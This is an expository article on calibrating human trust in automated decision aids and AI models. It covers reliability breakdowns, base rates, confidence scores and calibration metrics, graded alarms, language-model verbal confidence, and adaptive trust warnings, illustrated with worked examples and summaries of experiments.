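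An expert who is right 95% of the time would reach a resolution of 0.9 by the same method, because when she disagrees with the aid, the aid is usually wrong. Agreement with the aid is therefore a reasonable guide for people who hardly need it, but a poor one for beginners. It also fails when the user and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, because the user will then agree with the aid when it is wrong and trust it more.

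### When users stop relying on the aid

With an aid like the pump controller, whose performance is hidden while the operator works by hand, a few chance failures can stop the user from learning how reliable the aid is. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time, the user is right 75% of the time on her own, and she works by hand whenever her trust falls below 0.75. If her trust starts at 0.9 and the share is 0.1, two failures in a row lower it to 0.73, and she stops using the aid. On average, it takes about 110 uses for two failures in a row to occur. Because she no longer sees the aid's successes, her trust stays at 0.73 even though the aid is much better than she is. If she could still see its advice and the outcome while working by hand, one success would bring her trust back above 0.75.

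Too much trust is easier to correct than too little in this situation if the aid's failures are common and visible, because the user keeps relying on the aid and sees them. Too little trust can last indefinitely. Lee and See suggest that trust in the dairy experiments may not have fully recovered when the automation improved partly because an unused controller is hard to observe.

Operators could be very reluctant to return to automatic control. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. When disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic control, even when continuing by hand led to catastrophic failure. They did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. A lack of recent evidence about the automatic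 controllers could explain the reluctance to use them, but so could the operators' confidence in their own skill. In a car navigation study cited by Lee and See, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident of finding their own way.

### When the aid changes

Software is often updated, and an update can make a user's experience with an aid misleading even when it makes the aid more accurate. Suppose the harbour user has learned to follow the aid in clear pictures and rely on herself in fog, which makes her right 85% of the time. A new version is right in 80% of clear pictures and 90% of foggy ones, which raises its overall accuracy from 80% to 83%. If she keeps to her old rule, her own accuracy falls to 78%, because the aid has become worse in clear pictures and she doesn't benefit from its improvement in fog. She would now do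 better to follow the aid in all pictures, which would make her right 83% of the time.

How soon she notices depends on what she can see. If the aid still displays its label in fog and she learns the true answer, then in the simple model with a share of 0.1, her trust in the aid on foggy pictures rises from 0.6 to above 0.75 after about seven of them, or 21 pictures in all. If she hides the label while she works, she may never find out. Users could need many hundreds of uses to relearn errors that occur once in 500, and the developers may release another update before then.

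Lee and See report that when an aid started with low reliability and later improved, people's trust and reliance stayed lower. In the simple model, starting trust has almost no influence after 30 uses, because only 4% of the original gap remains. But people who have given up on the aid don't reach 30 uses. To correct their trust, someone has to tell them that the aid has changed or give them a reason to try it again.

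## Reliability figures broken down by condition

Developers can test an aid on far more cases than one user will ever see, and they can choose the cases. A user who encounters fog twice a year learns little about how reliable the aid is in it. The developers can collect 200 foggy pictures, check every label and give her the result before she starts using the aid.

How much reliability figures help depends on how finely they divide the results. With only an overall figure, the harbour user would follow the aid on every picture. Separate figures for clear and foggy pictures would let her see when to overrule it.

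A breakdown is useful only if the aid's failures cluster in particular conditions, because an aid that failed at random would score about the same in all of them. Many failures of real automation are systematic, which is why Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, studied command teams working with imperfect software agents.

### Choosing and testing the conditions

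Developers first need conditions that a user can recognise without knowing the right answer, such as fog. "Ferries that look like freighters" would be unsuitable, because a user who could pick those out would hardly need the aid. Developers can find candidate conditions in a confusion matrix, a table showing which classes the aid mistakes for which others. They can also start from failures common in similar aids, run software that searches for groups of cases with unusually many errors, or collect reports from users.

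Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, suggest how to write up the results. A description should be short enough to remember and should help the user decide whether to overrule the aid and what to do instead. It should cover only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

Known failures are worth describing to users, who may have to work with them for a long time. Correcting one failure in a neural network can cause others, and the extra training data may be expensive or hard to find.

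Suppose the developers of the harbour aid test it on 200 clear pictures and 200 foggy ones, half of them ferries and half freighters. Their summary might look like this:

| Condition | Correct | Plausible range | Correct when the label is "ferry" | Correct when the label is "freighter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 180 of 200 (90%) | 85% to 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Fog | 120 of 200 (60%) | 53% to 67% | 70% | 57% |
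| Night | not tested | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The last two columns show the types of error. In fog, the aid mislabels 65 of the 100 ferries but only 15 of the 100 freighters. It therefore labels 50 ships "ferry", 35 of them correctly, and 150 ships "freighter", 85 of them correctly. If mistaking a ferry for a freighter is dangerous, the user should check the "freighter" labels first in fog. She couldn't have worked this out from the 60% figure.

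The night row shows the range of use. Without it, a user on a late shift would probably assume the overall figure still applied. The summary also needs the software version number, since an update can make every row out of date.

### When faults are rare

A figure can be accurate and still mislead users whose cases differ from the test cases. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of faults and also goes off in 5% of cases where nothing is wrong. The chance that an alert is right depends on how common faults are:

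> share of alerts that are right = (0.90 × fault rate) ÷ (0.90 × fault rate + 0.05 × (1 − fault rate))

The table applies this to 10,000 cases in two factories that use the same alarm.

| | 1% of cases faulty | 20% of cases faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 90 of 100 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Alerts that are right | 15% | 82% |
| Silences that are right | 99.9% | 97.4% |
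| All cases judged correctly | 95% | 94% |

The alarm's overall accuracy is almost the same in both factories, but only about one in seven alerts is correct in the first, compared with four in five in the second. Overall accuracy is an especially poor guide when faults are rare, because an alarm that never went off in the first factory would still be right 99% of the time.

Developers can easily make this mistake, because they need many faults to test an alarm and so tend to collect test cases in which faults are common. If they test with 20% faulty cases and advertise that 82% of alerts are right, workers in the first factory will find that 85% of their alerts are false and may conclude that the alarm is broken. It would be better to give the catch rate and the false alarm rate, and to work out the share of right alerts from each factory's own fault rate.

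The harbour summary has the same weakness, because its figures are calculated as if ferries and freighters were equally common. In a port where nine ships in ten are ferries, a "freighter" label given in fog would be right only 13% of the time, not 57%.

### When the tests are few

If an aid gets 18 of 20 test cases right, its score is 90%, but its true reliability could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. This range comes from a standard formula, the Wilson interval:

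> range = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share correct, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. The lower limit makes sense because an aid that is right 70% of the time has only about a 4% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 right. With 180 right out of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 93%.

Developers face a trade-off because the more conditions they distinguish, the fewer tests they have in each. If the aid scores 18 out of 20 in one condition and 14 out of 20 in another, the gap of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

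When developers search many conditions for weak ones, some may look weak by chance. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time in each of 40 conditions, and developers test 20 cases per condition. On average, nearly two conditions will score 15 out of 20 or lower. Warning users about those conditions would teach them to distrust the aid where it is as reliable as anywhere else. Developers can avoid this by retesting apparently weak conditions on new cases before warning users.

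### What people do with one overall figure

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied the effect of stating a single accuracy figure in three experiments with almost 3,800 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer.

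In the first experiment, the researchers told some groups that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and gave another group no figure. All groups saw the same predictions. After 20 cases, participants learned how many they had got right and that the model had got 16 right. They then did 20 more cases.

In the first half, people told a figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than people told 60% or 70% or given no figure. The effect was modest, with the stated figure accounting for about 4% of the variation in how often final answers matched the model's and 6% in how often people gave up an answer that disagreed with it. In the second half, after participants had seen the scores, these shares fell to 0.7% and 1.4%. Paying some participants for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

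Later experiments varied the model's accuracy in the first half. When it got only 55% right, people who had been told it was 90% accurate no longer followed it detectably more than people who had been told 60%. But the stated accuracy still had an effect when the two figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%.

People therefore respond to a stated figure, but a score from 20 cases can largely replace it in their judgment. Relying on the score is sensible if the aid faces different cases at work from those in its tests, but less so if the aid was unlucky in those 20 cases. An aid that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of 20. Yin and colleagues recommend that designers explain how uncertain such small samples are, so that users don't give up on an accurate model after a bad start.

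People's average reliance on the model changed, but none of this shows that they became better at telling good advice from bad. The stated figure didn't indicate which predictions were wrong, and the researchers measured how often people followed the model overall, not separately for right and wrong predictions.

Relying more on the model probably helped most participants, since only 3.4% of those in the first experiment did as well as the model in the first half. But by that standard, falsely claiming 95% accuracy would have helped them more than giving the true figure.

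Seeing the scores after the first half also led people in every group to agree with the model more often in the second half, even those who had heard that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. People had also just seen their own scores, which were usually lower than the model's. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that people compared the model with themselves more than with its advertised accuracy.

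Deciding whose answer to use means comparing the aid's accuracy with the user's own, so a breakdown by condition is incomplete without the user's accuracy in each condition. Yin and colleagues suggest measuring this by having people make some predictions themselves before they start using the model.

### Figures for one kind of output

Some aids give two kinds of output that differ greatly in reliability. In one system for identifying soldiers in combat, a device on the rifle sends out a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend without a working transponder. To use the aid well, a soldier needs to know how often targets that don't return a reply are hostile.

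Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used a simulated version of the system to test whether this kind of information helps people. Bryant (2009) summarises their work in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report for Canada's defence research agency. Their method is valuable because it defines how much a person should rely on the aid. It uses signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) and how readily they shoot (response bias).

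The best response bias follows from the aid's reliability and the costs of each kind of error. If r is the share of targets without a reply who are hostile, and the rest are friends, then an ideal user should:

> shoot if (likelihood of this appearance in an enemy ÷ likelihood in a friend) > ((1 − r) ÷ r) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

If the two errors are equally bad and r is 50%, the threshold is 1, so the soldier should go by whichever the target looks more like. When r is 80%, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the soldier should shoot unless the target's appearance is at least four times as likely in a friend as in an enemy. If r is still 80% but shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the threshold rises to 2.5, and the soldier should shoot only if the appearance is more than 2.5 times as likely in an enemy as in a friend. The researchers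 could compare each participant's actual bias with the ideal one to identify over-reliance and under-reliance.

Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. According to Bryant, telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance. People who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but beliefs about reliability were not closely related to reliance.

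This is better evidence of calibration than a change in how often people follow a model, because the researchers had worked out the right amount of reliance in advance. But the benefit was in response bias. A soldier who knows that 80% of targets without a reply are hostile can better judge how readily to shoot at them as a group, but can't use that figure to pick out the 20% who are friends.

In a later experiment by the same group, sensitivity improved when the display showed reliability as a graphic that faded as reliability fell. Users relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the reliability information with the identification than when it separated them.

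Hollands described a related study of automatic target detection in an email to Motherboard for its article *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. People who knew about the aid's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias. The article concludes that soldiers shot better especially when they knew how far to trust the system, but Hollands's account doesn't establish that. The improvement he reports came from having the aid, and users who know an aid's bias may do better to correct for it than to follow it.

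### Figures for particular conditions

Cabrera and colleagues tested a breakdown by condition directly. They gave each of 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images, or identifying birds. One group worked alone, a second had an AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and a third had the same AI plus a message on cases from two conditions where it performed poorly. A typical message was that the model was 20% accurate for this type of case.

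The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control which cases it got wrong. Each person saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 in one weak condition and 1 of 5 in the other. For the reviews, the weak conditions were texts of under 50 words and texts with more than three exclamation marks. For the images, they were easily confused pairs, such as clouds and glaciers, or two species of woodpecker.

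People who had the AI with the messages were more accurate than people working alone by an estimated 6 to 22 percentage points on the reviews and 0 to 16 points on the birds. There was no significant difference on the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. But the messages themselves made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks, compared with giving people the AI without them.

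The messages clearly helped people reject bad advice in one of the six weak conditions, the woodpeckers. People with the AI alone did worse there than people with no AI, because they accepted its wrong labels, and the messages removed this loss. In the other five weak conditions, the groups did not differ significantly.

The paper also reports that people relied more on the AI in ordinary cases when messages marked the cases where it was weak, but the evidence for this is weak. The significant differences on ordinary cases were between people with the AI and people without it, and the paper states that in the bird task the messages made no significant difference on those cases. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The reported effect is plausible, because users who know where the AI makes mistakes have less reason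 to doubt it elsewhere. It would also mean that they were better at judging when to trust the AI, which was right in 95% of the ordinary cases.

Each review is either genuine or fake, so when the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Yet people who saw the 20% figure did not become significantly more accurate on those reviews. The paper suggests that they didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Similarly, Yu's factory inspectors kept following a warning light that they believed was nearly always wrong. A message such as "the opposite answer is usually right" might work better than a percentage, at least when there are only two answers.

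People may also need practice to use such figures. According to the paper's fitted trend lines, accuracy among those who saw the messages rose over the 30 cases by about 18 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds. They rated their trust in the AI no differently from people who saw no messages, so trust ratings alone would not have shown even the gain on the woodpeckers.

These messages would be harder to provide in a real workplace. The experimenters knew which pictures showed woodpeckers, so the interface could mark them. A working aid would have to rely on its own label. It could show the warning whenever it gives one of the two woodpecker names, but it would miss any woodpecker it had labelled as something else. Software can check other conditions, such as the weather or the length of a text, without access to the correct answer. Even then, every case in a condition gets the same figure,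 and only a confidence score could distinguish one foggy picture from another.

### General-purpose models

A language model can attempt almost any task, so its developers can't list all the conditions that matter. The usual form of disclosure is a model card, a short document that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It states what a model is for, how the developers tested it, and how its performance varies between groups of people or circumstances. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no study had conclusively shown whether such information was useful, or to whom. The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues partly answers this for classification tasks with a few known weak spots. However, it tested single messages shown at the moment of decision, and a longer document that people read once, if at all, may help much less.

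Cards for language models consist mostly of scores on standard tests. A user who reads that a model got 90% on a science exam still has to guess from that score how well it will answer her tax question, and people may be bad at this kind of generalisation.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing an answer to another. The questions came from 79 kinds of task. They then compared these expectations with what language models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it. People who see a model succeed at impressive tasks may be encouraged to use it for others that it handles badly.

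Users can usually tell a hard question from an easy one, which makes difficulty a plausible condition to report. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that models made more mistakes on questions people found harder, but that users still needed to check answers to even the easiest questions. Newer models were also less likely than older ones to avoid a question, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. The models in both studies are now well out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems, though people's habit of generalising from a few successes has probably changed less.

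METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the length of a task as the condition. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. The curve has roughly this form:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)

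The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical agent with a horizon of four hours and b of 0.86, the chance of success is about 92% on a 15-minute task, 77% on a one-hour task and 23% on a 16-hour task. A user told only about the four-hour horizon might trust the agent with any shorter task, even though it would fail at almost a quarter of one-hour tasks.

Task length is useful because users can estimate it before they hand over the work, but an agent can do well on one one-hour task and badly on another. Results from software tasks with clear success criteria also may not carry over to messier work. METR designed the measure to track AI progress, not to help people decide what to delegate, so it would need to be tested separately as a guide for users.

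### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

EU law will require some of this disclosure. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices, must supply instructions for use to the organisations that deploy them.

The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, and how the provider measured it. They must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must report how the system performs for the specific people or groups on whom the deployer will use it. They must also explain the arrangements for human oversight and, where applicable, include information that helps deployers interpret the output.

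A provider could meet these requirements with a summary much like the harbour table, or with much less. Article 13 doesn't specify how many cases each figure must come from. It also doesn't require a plausible range for each figure, or an estimate of how often an alert will be right at the deployer's own fault rate. The information also goes to the organisation, so a hospital could receive a good breakdown that its radiologists never see.

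These duties were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A recruitment system built on a general-purpose language model can fall under Article 13, but the model itself doesn't fall under it merely because someone could use it for a high-risk task.

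## Confidence shown with each output

The ship may be a sharp outline in one foggy picture and a grey smudge in another. A confidence score can reflect that difference.

Suppose the harbour aid's confidence scores are accurate, and it gives 80% to a third of foggy pictures and 50% to the rest, which averages 60% as before. The user is right 75% of the time on her own, so she should now follow the aid on the pictures marked 80% and her own judgement on the rest. This raises her accuracy in fog from 75% to about 77%.

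This small gain depends on the scores being accurate and on the user reading them correctly and acting on them. When the score is low, she also needs a better answer of her own.

### How an aid produces a score

Most image classifiers compute a number for each possible label and scale these numbers to add up to 1. If the harbour aid gives 0.8 for "ferry" and 0.2 for "freighter", it labels the ship a ferry and can display 80% as its confidence. These class probabilities require no extra computation, but the one displayed is often too high, because training pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1 on the pictures the aid learns from.

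Developers can instead run a model several times with some randomness, or run several versions of it, and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence score. If eight runs out of ten produce "ferry", the score is 80%. Ten runs take ten times the computing of one, and the score is misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Software can also compare a new picture with the training pictures and lower the confidence score if none are similar. This can catch a type of ship or weather that is new to the aid, where class probabilities may stay high, but not confusion between familiar ships that look alike. Developers can convert the distance between the new picture and the training pictures into a percentage chance that the aid is right only after measuring how often it is right at each distance.

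Language models offer further ways to estimate confidence because they compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, took the probabilities of the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to 1. This is harder with free text, because a model can word the same fact in many ways, each with its own probability. For short answers, the researchers therefore showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

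Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence, either as a percentage or in words such as "I am fairly sure". Chatbot users usually see confidence expressed only in words. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence is less accurate than token probabilities, although prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning can make it more accurate.

### Testing scores against outcomes

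To test confidence scores, developers group outputs with similar scores and count how many are right. Suppose only 72 of 100 answers shown at 90% are right. A user who is right 75% of the time on her own would reasonably follow all 100, but would get three fewer right than if she had ignored the aid.

The expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps from all the groups:

> ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average score − share right|

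The table works this out for an aid that gives 200 answers.

| Score shown | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 72 (72%) | 18 points | 9 points |
| 70% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 0 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 points | 2 points |
| All | 200 | 138 (69%) | | 11 points |

The average score is 76%, only 7 points above the share of right answers. The ECE is higher because it averages the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so the aid's underconfidence at 50% doesn't cancel its overconfidence at 90%.

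A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. An aid that is right 80% of the time and displays 80% beside every answer has an ECE of zero, but the user can't tell from its scores which answers are more likely to be right. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the aid in the table has an AUC of only 0.55.

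The aid's developers could recalibrate the scores by displaying 72% in place of 90%, and 60% in place of 50%. That would reduce the ECE on these answers to zero, but the AUC would stay at 0.55 because the answers would keep the same order. The user could then judge more accurately how often the aid is right, but she would be no better at picking out its mistakes.

### Do scores improve decisions?

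*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the most encouraging experiment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a flight simulator with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

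Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, in which the wings lose lift. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, which is direct evidence of better calibration. When their first response to the ice did not work, they were more likely to reverse it. The pilots were experts and could feel and see how the aircraft responded, so they had other evidence to use when the aid's confidence was low.

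People without such expertise gained less in an experiment reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). The 72 participants, recruited online, predicted whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age and occupation. Beside each fact, they saw how many people in ten with that attribute earned over $50,000. After 20 practice cases, they made 40 predictions, each time choosing between their own answer and a model's. They earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

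Half the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were accurate. They also chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so that participants would see many uncertain predictions.

When people weren't shown the model's confidence scores, they chose its answer about equally often at every confidence level. With the scores, they chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, but there was little difference below that. This held even for participants who had to decide whether to let the model make the prediction without seeing its answer. People's reliance better matched the model's reliability when they had the scores, but their final answers were no more accurate.

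The reason is that when a participant and the model disagreed, the model was right more than half the time in every confidence band, even at low confidence. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them must be right when they disagree, and the model was more accurate than unaided participants in every band (75% against 65% overall). No rule for overruling the model based on the confidence score alone could therefore have beaten always following it. The scores led people to defer to the model more often when its confidence was high, but they seldom disagreed with it in those cases anyway.

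Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores would help more if people knew things the model did not. They tried to create this situation in some groups of participants by withholding marital status from the model and telling participants so. But without it, the model's accuracy on separate test data fell only from 84% to 83%, so the extra fact gave people little advantage.

People's confidence in their own answers also affects whether they follow the AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a participant's own answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. Someone who adopted half of these recommendations at one level of confidence would adopt about 37% when one point more confident.

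These participants had heard that the AI was about 76% accurate, yet they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. If the AI did about as well on these tasks as on earlier ones, they rejected much good advice. Resisting advice when confident is sensible if confidence is a good guide to being right, but an accurate score for the AI would not by itself have corrected any overconfidence participants had in their own answers.

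### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, shows confidence as one of a few levels that a busy operator can take in at a glance. Designers of safety alarms often accept many false alerts to catch every real threat, but people start to ignore an alarm after many false alerts. Graded alarms are meant to reduce this "cry wolf" effect.

The factory alarm described earlier, which was right in only 15% of its alerts where faults were rare, shows how grading could help. Suppose it now shows red when it is more confident and amber when it is less so:

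| Alert | Real faults | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Amber | 30 | 455 | 6% |
| Both | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Splitting alerts into red and amber doesn't detect any more faults, but it lets a worker with little time check the 100 red alerts and find 60 faults. If all the alerts looked the same, checking 100 at random would find about 15. However, workers may stop checking amber alerts altogether and miss the other 30 faults.

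Yang and Shah tested a graded alarm in a simulated military task, which Robohub described while the experiment was under way. Participants kept four drones in level flight while searching the drones' photographs for threats, helped by either the graded alarm or one that showed only "threat" or "no threat". Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) reported in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* that a more transparent system may lessen the cry wolf effect.

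Users should lose less trust after a false amber alert than after a false red one, because most amber alerts are false and one more is little evidence that the alarm is unreliable. An average change in trust across all alerts would not show whether users made this distinction.

Designers can also show levels of confidence when an alarm system detects no threat. The alarm in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a study of subway security, has four levels: danger, warning, possibly safe and safe. A screener could recheck bags marked "possibly safe", which would not set off an ordinary alarm.

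### What a language model's wording conveys

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people could judge from a language model's explanations how likely its answers were to be right. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o. The multiple-choice questions covered subjects such as physics and history, and the short-answer questions were trivia. Participants saw the explanations but not the models' internal scores.

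The models' internal scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, especially on multiple-choice questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

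Some of the overestimation may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set. Participants who knew roughly how well the model performed on ordinary questions would have overestimated it here. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends only on whether people rated right answers above wrong ones.

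In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of their internal scores. People trusted an answer much more when the wording was confident. The wording was unrelated to the scores, so even an unfounded "I am sure" raised people's trust.

The length of the explanation had a similar effect. Explanations were about 100 words, about 30 words, or left out, so that people saw only the answer and the statement of confidence. People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A developer who adds detail to make answers more helpful may therefore raise users' trust without giving them any reason for it.

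The researchers then simulated a model whose wording reflects its internal score by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" with a low score. Both ECE and AUC improved. This suggests that people can make good use of verbal uncertainty when it is accurate, though no participant used such a model.

As in the census experiment, better judgement about the model did not lead to more correct answers. Participants gave the same answer as the model in 82% of their multiple-choice responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who know a better one or can look it up, and these participants could do neither.

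Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the models' explanations sounded more confident than their internal scores warranted. Developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. A model may also generate text that fits the answer it has already given, including reasons for it. Much newer models have since replaced the three in the study, so the gap between score and wording may now be larger or smaller.

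Developers can test verbal confidence just as they test a percentage. If 72 of 100 answers that begin "I am sure" are right, developers can decide whether 72% is high enough for that phrase, and change the wording if it isn't.

### Warnings when trust seems too high or too low

Users may stop noticing a score that is always on the screen. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish such static methods from adaptive ones, which respond to the user's trust. An adaptive aid might warn the harbour user only when she takes less than a second to accept each of several labels made in fog with scores of 50%. To do this, the software must detect when she trusts it too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, observe that many researchers had studied continuous displays but few had studied how to detect or correct poor calibration.

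Wischnewski and her co-authors suggest gauging trust by how much the user engages with the aid, since a passive user may trust it too much and one who keeps intervening may trust it too little. But the best amount of checking depends on the aid's reliability, so the software has to estimate reliability too.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates both. It places the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts:

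> trust gap = estimated user trust − estimated trustworthiness

A positive gap above a set threshold counted as over-trust, and a negative gap of the same size counted as under-trust. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring tasks. When the gap indicated over-trust, users saw a reminder to check the output carefully because the system could make mistakes. When it indicated under-trust, they saw a message that the system generally performed well and that they could rely on it.

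The estimate of the user's trust came mainly from whether they accepted each answer, and partly from their ratings. The estimate of trustworthiness relied more on manual input from a hidden researcher, who inserted flaws, chose when to correct or explain an answer, and entered a judgement of how serious each event was.

The test had 15 sessions, one per participant, with 144 recorded steps. Reminders to check the output had little visible effect. The system detected over-trust and displayed only the reminder on 26 steps, and estimated user trust stayed the same on 21 of them. Estimated trust also stayed the same after 16 of 25 drops in the chatbot's performance.

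Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness on all six over-trust steps where the researchers tried it. But the system raised its estimate of trustworthiness after every correction, which narrowed the gap even if the user's trust did not fall. On three of the six steps, the user's trust rose. Because the researchers chose when to intervene and had no comparison group, the test can't show what effect any of the interventions had.

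The system set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, its score on a general knowledge test, while participants' initial trust averaged 0.658. The system therefore classed participants as under-trusting at the start of every session, before the chatbot had answered any questions. This classification triggers encouragement to rely on the chatbot, but the participants' caution may have been justified, since a general test score is a poor guide to legal work.

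The thresholds also did not work as intended. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold because the researchers considered them the riskiest, yet the system intervened least often on them, at 64% of steps, because the gaps were smaller. Across all tasks, it detected a problem on about 72% of steps, which is close to a constant warning.

Ding and colleagues propose starting from the chatbot's record on the same kind of task, or not judging the user's trust until there is enough evidence. They also want the system to keep track of the evidence behind each estimate, because the size of a gap between the user's trust and the system's estimate of its own reliability doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

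## Displays, behaviour summaries and explanations

The harbour user can tell from a confidence score of 50% that a label is doubtful, but not what went wrong. Fog may have hidden half the hull, or the aid may have mistaken a crane on the quay for part of the ship. To find out, she needs more observability. Designers can provide this with a live display of what the aid is doing, recordings of how it behaves in important situations, or a reason for each output.

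Displays, behaviour summaries and explanations could improve users' calibration by showing the aid's mistakes and the situations in which it makes them. They could also make the aid look more competent than it is, so that users accept more of its advice whether or not it is right. Experiments have found both effects.

### Live displays of state, reasons and outcomes

Most research on live displays concerns people who supervise vehicles or industrial plants. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the SAT model of what such a display should contain. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a changing environment, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. The SAT model applies these three steps to the machine. The examples below are for an imaginary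 drone searching a beach.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | The drone's position and fuel, the search area and the planned route |
| 2 | Reasons for the actions, and the constraints behind them | The route avoids the cliffs because the wind there is too strong |
| 3 | Expected outcomes and their uncertainty | Arrival in 12 minutes with 30% of the fuel left, or 16 minutes if the wind rises |

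An operator doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues point out that someone short of time may decide well enough from the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons.

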